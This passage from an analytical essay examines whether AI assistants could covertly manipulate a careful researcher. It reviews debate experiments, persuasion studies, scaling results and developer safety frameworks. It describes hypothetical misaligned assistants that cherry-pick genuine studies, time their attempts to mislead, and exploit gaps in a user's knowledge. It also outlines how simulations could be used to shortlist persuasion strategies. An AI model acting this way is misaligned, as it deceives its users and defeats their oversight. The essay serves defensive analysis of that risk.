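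Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use. A single AI convinced the judges about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, the judges became much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. That trade-off seems reasonable for a conclusion her reputation depends on, though perhaps not for every footnote.

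Later experiments with human judges also favour debate, mostly with smaller gains. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 per cent, while a single AI adviser reduced it by 1.3 per cent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent after debate. The paper also claims the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but the rise there, from 51 to 58 per cent, could easily be chance.

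None of these results involve a system far more capable than its judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier work that compared several methods of oversight in simple games. For a given gap in ability, debate worked best, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Khan and colleagues say their models were trained in ways that encouraged honesty, so debate might not work with deceptive ones. They also leave open whether it would work when the evidence is a whole published literature rather than one short story.

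The researcher would need to choose her critic carefully. Blair recommends consulting models from different sources that can't communicate with each other, and looking closely at where they disagree. A second copy of the same model would be a poor critic because it would probably share any hidden aim. Even models from different companies might mislead her in the same direction. Blair also warns that someone who consults several models may end up believing whichever deceptive argument is most compelling. A small, older model might be more trustworthy but less able to find what a stronger one had concealed.

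Flattery could also undermine the exercise, because if she tells both systems what she believes, they may both agree with her. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models tend to favour positions that match the judge's. She should therefore keep her view to herself and assign the critic a side, as most of the debate experiments did. The same study found that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe, so the critic may argue its assigned side less convincingly if it doesn't believe it.

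### Colleagues, and doing without the assistant

A human reviewer has the advantage of not having been part of the conversation, but one who sees only the finished paper needs detailed knowledge of the literature to notice what is missing. The studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) show how hard it is to help people judge the output of an AI they know is usually right. A colleague who checks the assistant's ten approved studies and finds no errors would be in that situation. The colleague would do better to search for studies before seeing the draft and then compare lists.

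Extra reviewers help only if they work independently. If each has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the missing studies, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one of two independent reviewers will notice them. If the second reviewer asks the first reviewer's AI assistant, the chance may stay close to 50 per cent. One reader of GPAI Policy Lab's policy argued that AI could fairly settle a disagreement if both parties consented. If the assistant were misaligned, it would then be settling the disputes in which a colleague might have exposed the problem.

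The only complete protection against direct influence is not to use the assistant, which works even for people who couldn't win an argument with it. One commenter on Blair's essay suggested adding this to its list of remedies, as a policy of never talking to language models for any reason. The commenter didn't argue for the policy and only wanted to remind people that it was available.

If the researcher stops using the assistant, she loses all its help, and it can still influence her through other people. Blair replied that anyone so worried would also have to avoid people who talk to language models. Even so, she would be much less exposed to its influence, because her colleagues don't choose her sources or frame her questions every day.

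Deciding when to stop is harder. Blair thought that isolation would probably become the best policy, but expected to use models safely for another couple of months or so. Blair also expected to grow uncomfortable with systems at around the level of GPT-5. Another commenter compared this to a frog in slowly heating water and asked Blair to revisit the question when the time was up. Blair set a reminder for three months, and in a later comment judged that the models were still too limited for meaningful deception.

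Blair may have been right each time. But someone who plans to stop using a system once it can deceive them has to judge its abilities while still using it, and a system that could deceive them might also persuade them that it can't yet. Elster's account suggests choosing the stopping point in advance and having someone else apply it. For example, the researcher and a colleague could agree that she will stop using assistants to select evidence once an independent evaluator reports that the assistants can covertly influence experts on questions in the experts' own field.

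A person can also abstain partially, like the commenter on GPAI Policy Lab's policy who writes every line of code himself. The researcher could choose her questions and search for studies without AI, then use the assistant to translate, format and criticise a finished argument. She would lose some speed but keep control of the decisions where a manipulator would have the most influence. Of the measures she could take alone, this one probably depends least on her ability to recognise manipulation.

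She would still have to watch the editing. Another reader of the policy said that drafts written with AI tend to drift from what the writer intended, and that this can happen even when the writer makes every edit. Blair's suggestion to prefer actions that are easy to reverse would help. If she keeps the draft she wrote without AI, she can compare it with the final version and restore anything that changed without good reason. The suggestion is less useful for the decision to publish, which is hard to reverse.

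### Whether the rules are still worth having

The best defence of these rules is that they suit the assistants people use now, which misremember sources, agree too readily and sometimes choose evidence badly. Nobody wrote the rules to withstand a hostile superintelligence. Opening the original source will expose a misquotation whether it was malicious or a mistake. GPAI Policy Lab also argues that writing a rule down makes it specific, and that people need specific rules to notice when they are breaking them.

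Some present dangers may be less serious than the rules suggest. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) discusses the fear that sycophantic AI will constantly confirm people's views, and concludes that its own evidence "should assuage such worries". Even if sycophancy does little harm to people's decisions, the researcher would still have reasons to check sources and practise writing.

The rules could also build habits that she will need later. If she has spent three years searching databases and drafting without help, she can reduce her use of the assistant fairly easily. Someone who has forgotten how to do these things may keep using a system they have begun to distrust. Her dated outlines would show how she reasoned before more capable models arrived, and she and her colleagues could compare them with her later work.

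However, the rules may make her too confident. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the assistant selects evidence fairly, then checks two hundred sources and finds every summary accurate. She should still be 90 per cent sure, because an assistant that cherry-picked genuine studies and summarised them accurately would have passed the same checks. Most people would probably feel much surer. A long log of approvals might also reassure her readers without good reason.

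An experiment could test whether the metacontract's protection outweighs the false confidence by randomly assigning people to work with or without it for several weeks, and secretly giving half of each group an assistant with a hidden aim. It would measure how far that assistant steered people and how sure they were that they hadn't been steered. Meanwhile, the researcher could reduce the risk by adding a line to her rules that lists what her checks don't cover, starting with the studies the assistant never showed her.

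## How soon such capability might arrive

The housing researcher's rules suit the assistants she uses now. The fourth premise behind the concession is that a system able to defeat those rules could arrive while she still depends on them, and before anything better protects her. "The power to manipulate people" is too vague to date, so it helps to separate three thresholds that AI systems might reach at different times:

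1. **Out-persuading experts.** A system changes strangers' minds in a text conversation more than skilled humans do.
2. **Steering a collaborator.** Over weeks, it covertly steers someone who works with it regularly.
3. **Steering a guarded collaborator.** It does the same to someone who suspects it might and follows rules like the metacontract's.

AI systems have reached the first threshold. In the 2026 contests, they were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, but they lost their lead over the debaters when they had to write as briefly and slowly as humans.

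The published evidence doesn't show that any system has reached the second. Kalla's eight-week experiment came closest to testing it and found almost no average effect, but many participants may never have raised the subject the chatbot had been told to argue about. The chatbots that secretly promoted books and investment funds did steer people, but only in single sessions and on low-stakes choices.

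Researchers have hardly begun to test the third. The Princeton experiment gave some book buyers a warning and visible labels, which made little difference, but those buyers had no rules to follow and little to lose.

The second and third thresholds may be close together for some decisions and far apart for others. A one-sided selection of genuine studies would pass every check in the metacontract, so a system that could use one to steer an ordinary collaborator could probably steer a careful one too. It would be much harder to make the researcher abandon a conclusion she knows well if she has sampled the literature at random.

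### From parity with humans to beating experts

Studies of older models suggested that AI and human persuaders were about equally good. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants and 12 estimates. The AI systems' average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that advantage would be half a point.

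That average combines experiments on models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which wrote a single short message while others held a conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in chronological order, the average at first slightly favored humans, then moved to zero. The models may have improved, but later studies also used conversation more often. After adjusting for format and subject, they found GPT-3 models more persuasive than GPT-4 models, which is hard to believe. They warn that this analysis may be fitting noise, since it estimates six numbers from only 12 results.

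One of the seven studies had already found an AI system more persuasive than people with a financial incentive to persuade. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and paid them for correct answers. A human or AI persuader argued for the right answer on about half the questions and the wrong one on the rest. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

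People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent of the answers right. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer, the figure rose to 82 per cent, and when it argued for the wrong answer, it fell to 55 per cent. Human persuaders had a smaller effect in both directions, with figures of 78 and 62 per cent. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not clearly beat humans overall, although it was better at arguing for wrong answers. The DeepSeek comparison is weaker because the human persuaders came from the earlier experiment.

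Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, about a year before the last of the 2026 contests. The shift from parity to a clear lead over champions probably exaggerates how much the models improved during that year, because experimenters also learned to get more out of them by letting them hold a conversation and telling them to rely on information.

The reason for the AI's lead also seems to vary between experiments. Liu and colleagues found that Claude used more words expressing total certainty, such as "completely", and that this might explain part of its advantage. But according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the AI in the 2026 contests used fewer such words than the humans, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. This is a reason to be careful about extrapolating a trend from these results.

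### What has made models more persuasive

Experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025 suggest that a model's persuasive power depends at least as much on factors that are harder to observe as on its size. If so, outsiders can't track persuasive power just by monitoring how much computing power developers use. The table gives the gains the researchers measured, in points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

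| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer release of GPT-4o, compared with an older one of probably the same size | 3.5 |
| Instructions to argue with facts and evidence, compared with a simple request to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (openly available models) | 2.3 |
| The same (leading commercial models) | 0.6 |
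| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The gain from size follows a logarithm:

gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(increase in computing power)

A hundredfold increase in computing power would therefore add about 3.2 points. Matching the 3.5-point difference between the two releases of GPT-4o would take roughly a 160-fold increase, yet OpenAI released them less than eight months apart. The difference must come mostly from post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed, and the company may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive.

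Among commercial models, size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness. Grok-3 probably took about 12 times as much computing power to train as GPT-4o, but it shifted people's opinions by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the newer version of GPT-4o.

Small models can gain a lot too. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts) went from about 6 points to about 9 when the predictor chose its replies, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone could run a model of that size on a good laptop, outside any large developer's control.

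These results make it more plausible that such capability will arrive early. A developer could make its assistant considerably more persuasive with one update, without building a larger model. The developer might not find out until someone tested the assistant, and the researcher would see only a new version number.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive choices from these experiments would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. But about 30 per cent of the claims made under those conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Someone who follows the metacontract would catch many of the false claims because she opens the originals. So the methods that helped AI pass the first threshold could make the third harder to reach.

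This protection may not last, because the inaccuracies seem to be a by-product of making models more persuasive. When the team told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. A developer that trained a model to be accurate as well as persuasive might therefore lose little persuasiveness.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in October 2023 that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. AI has arguably reached superhuman persuasion already, if persuading strangers better than champion debaters counts. Altman gave no date, and he didn't distinguish between winning an argument and influencing a colleague without being noticed.

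General progress has also been fast. In January 2026, METR estimated that the length of tasks leading AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every three months since 2024. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Longer tasks matter for the second threshold because steering someone over weeks is a long task. But a computer can score most of METR's tasks, and a system could become much better at those without becoming better at influencing people.

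### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Making models larger may add little more to the persuasiveness of single messages. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues, then tested the messages on 25,982 people. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points to the messages' persuasive effect. But the larger models' advantage seemed to come mostly from writing coherently, staying on topic and arguing for their assigned side, which the largest models already did perfectly. Once the team adjusted for this, size no longer made a significant difference.

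*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, a 2024 preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, concluded that larger models "will not much increase" the persuasiveness of political messages. The published version changed "will" to "may". The more cautious wording seems right, because nobody had trained these models to persuade, and a model that always stays on topic could still learn to argue better. Later experiments with conversations also found that larger models were more persuasive. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every increase in general ability brings more influence.

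Repeated contact may also weaken an AI's influence. In the quiz experiment, people followed Claude's suggestion about 13 percentage points more often than a human's on the first question, but the gap shrank by about a point with each further question. By the tenth, it would have been about 4 points. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues found that people followed Claude's suggestions less often after they had stayed at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it. The rate fell from 72.6 per cent to 60.5 per cent. The same experience with a human persuader made no significant difference. People seem to have noticed that Claude was unreliable and adjusted, which the researcher would also need to do over weeks.

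A patient assistant would be harder to catch than one that argues for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose the researcher has a 20 per cent chance of noticing each attempt to mislead her. After five attempts, the chance that she has noticed at least one is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent

An assistant that spread the five attempts over a month would only delay this. If it misled her only on subjects where she had a 2 per cent chance of noticing, her chance of noticing at least one attempt would fall to about 10 per cent. So the assistant would gain more by choosing its subjects well than by misleading her rarely, and to choose well it would need to know what she doesn't know.

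### Whether a system could learn to do it

The most interesting argument for a long wait is that manipulation is harder to train than mathematics or programming. Developers have made rapid progress in those fields partly because a computer can check an answer within seconds, which lets a model practise millions of times. Influence on a person appears slowly and is hard to measure. If a researcher changes her mind in June, the cause may be something her AI assistant wrote in April, a conference talk or a new dataset.

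A standard rule of thumb shows how much the noise matters. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about this many people in each:

people per group = 16 / d²

Detecting an effect as large as that of Kalla's single open conversation (0.36) would take about 120 people per group. Detecting one as small as his covert chatbot's (0.034) would take nearly 14,000 per group, all using the chatbot for eight weeks. A developer improving a covert strategy by trial and error would have to repeat that experiment for every variation.

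That is too expensive for a university, but not for a company with 100 million users, which could fill both groups with fewer than 0.03% of them. Companies also get quicker signals, such as whether a user buys something, accepts an edit or comes back the next day. For a company selling a product, a purchase is almost exactly the result it wants. A change in someone's view of rent control is much harder to detect, but the researcher leaves a record of which sources she approves and which edits she rejects.

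Practising on simulated users would be faster still. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to target vulnerable users within a few rounds of such practice. But simulated people may not react as real ones do, as the results from Peng and colleagues' imitations and Moore and colleagues' simple program suggest. A model trained only on simulations might therefore learn tricks that fail on real people.

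A developer could get around much of this by using simulations to make a shortlist. Suppose there are 10,000 possible strategies whose effects follow a bell curve, and the effect of each in simulation has a correlation of 0.3 with its effect on real people. The developer could choose in three ways:

| Method | Expected advantage over an average strategy (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Take the best of the 10,000 in simulation | 1.2 |
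| Test 100 random strategies accurately on real people and take the best | 2.5 |
| Shortlist the best 100 in simulation, test those on real people and take the best | 3.2 |

Even a poor simulation helps a developer who can check its results against real users. Such checks reduce the problem of predicting people's reactions, but they find strategies that work on many people and may miss the one that works on the researcher.

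A system might also not need special training in persuasion. The AI systems that beat the debaters were ordinary commercial models instructed to persuade, and they won largely through knowledge and fast writing, which developers had improved for other reasons. Skills from other work could also help with the second threshold. An agent that can keep track of a large software project for a week could presumably remember which definitions the researcher has accepted.

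But the training argument is still strong where the AI has an aim of its own. A company can reward its assistant for selling things, but nobody rewards a misaligned system for progress towards an aim its developer doesn't know about, unless that aim overlaps with something the developer does reward. The system would have to adapt skills it learned for other purposes, and any practice on real users would risk exposing it. An assistant that covertly serves a company, government or advertiser could therefore reach the second and third thresholds well before one that covertly pursues its own aim.

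### What developers and regulators watch for

Some developers have set warning thresholds for manipulation. King (2026), *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes a new "critical capability level" in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models. The level covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour through direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company calls this level exploratory.

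Google DeepMind bases tests of its own models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on its experiments on policy, investments and health supplements. It concluded from them that success at manipulation in one subject does not predict success in another. A model that performed poorly on supplements could therefore still be good at steering research, which the experiments did not cover. The company plans to study manipulation on subjects about which people hold deep personal beliefs, through audio and video, and by models that act on their own.

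A model could cross the researcher's third threshold while remaining far below Google DeepMind's, because slanting a paper on rent control is not what safety frameworks usually mean by severe harm. The tests also involve strangers in short sessions, and they concern people misusing a model rather than a model misusing its position. Anthropic also has tiers for harmful manipulation, which it has tested on simulated targets.

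OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the list of risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent document. It said it would address persuasion in other ways, such as limiting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse. This is a reasonable way to handle a campaign that breaks the rules, because the company can close the campaign's account. It offers less protection if the model itself is the problem, because closing accounts would not stop the model from manipulating its other users.

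Developers who sign the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assess harmful manipulation as one of four named systemic risks. The others are loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code is voluntary and concentrates on harm to large populations and on people who make high-stakes decisions. It might cover an official who writes housing law, but probably not a researcher whose work that official reads.

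### Forecasts

Researchers would need to give successive generations of models the same test of covert influence on careful people to make a sound forecast of when AI will reach the third threshold. METR has something like this for software tasks. The persuasion experiments don't form such a series because their human opponents, subjects, formats and measures of success differ.

The closest thing to a trend is Hackenburg and colleagues' estimate that a larger model, with ten times the computing power, will shift strangers' agreement by 1.6 points more. The ability to sway strangers has already passed the first threshold. Nobody knows how such gains translate into the ability to steer a suspicious colleague for a month.

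Other predictions are less specific. *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a LessWrong post about its author's own experiment, calls it "trivial" that AI will "eventually" become vastly superhuman at persuasion, since it could discover people's secrets, fears and desires and then bribe or blackmail them. "Eventually" could mean two years or fifty. The prediction may be true, but it concerns coercion or bribery more than covert manipulation, because someone who receives a blackmail threat knows about it.

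Forecasts of general AI are not a reliable guide to when AI could manipulate its users. Their dates would be too late if Altman is right that AI's persuasive ability develops ahead of its general intelligence, and too early if progress in mathematics and programming doesn't carry over to influencing people. The size of the error is unknown in either case.

The evidence supports a rough judgment about the premise that such a system could arrive while people still rely on rules like the researcher's. AI systems passed the first threshold within about a year of the studies that suggested parity, and a single update can change a model's persuasiveness by several points, so it would be unwise to assume that her rules will be safe for the rest of her career. A system with hidden instructions might already be able to steer her on close decisions in subjects she doesn't know well. There is much weaker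 evidence that a misaligned system will soon be able to overturn her firm conclusions without her noticing.

### Why the third threshold could pass unnoticed

People learned that AI had passed the first threshold because researchers held contests and counted the results. But if a system covertly steered a careful person, that person would not know it and so could not report it.

Even experts have trouble telling how persuasive current systems are. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities substantially less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics, and that it is hard to say how persuasive AI was even three months ago. Research is also slow. Hölbling and colleagues' paper appeared in December 2025, about seven months after they finished searching for studies, and many of those studies had tested models that were already old. A trial of the third threshold would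 take longer than most of those studies because it has to last for weeks.

The trial would also need many participants. Suppose researchers recruited 200 careful professionals, gave half of them an assistant with a hidden aim, and measured their views after eight weeks. If the assistant shifted views by 0.2 standard deviations, the trial would have only about a 29 per cent chance of detecting it. Researchers would need about 800 people to raise that chance to 80 per cent. A small trial could easily miss a real effect and give false reassurance.

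Consent makes the problem harder. If the researchers tell participants that the assistant may have a hidden aim, the participants will be more suspicious than usual. If they don't, they will deceive professionals about their own work and may introduce errors into papers that other people rely on. They could use invented projects instead, but people are unlikely to defend a conclusion they don't care about as carefully as one they do.

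The ability to manipulate people will probably develop in some areas before others. A system might first be able to steer careful people on unfamiliar statistical methods, later on the choice of studies, and only much later on their main conclusions. Each step could look like an ordinary improvement, with the assistant giving more useful advice and people accepting more of it.

Under the stopping rule suggested earlier, the researcher would stop using assistants to select evidence once an independent evaluator reported that the assistants could covertly influence experts in their own field. If no evaluator runs that test, she will carry on using them. She and her colleague could choose a trigger they are more likely to see, such as good evidence that a system has passed the second threshold. They could also set a date after which she selects her own evidence unless someone has run the test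 and found that the assistants failed to steer people like her.
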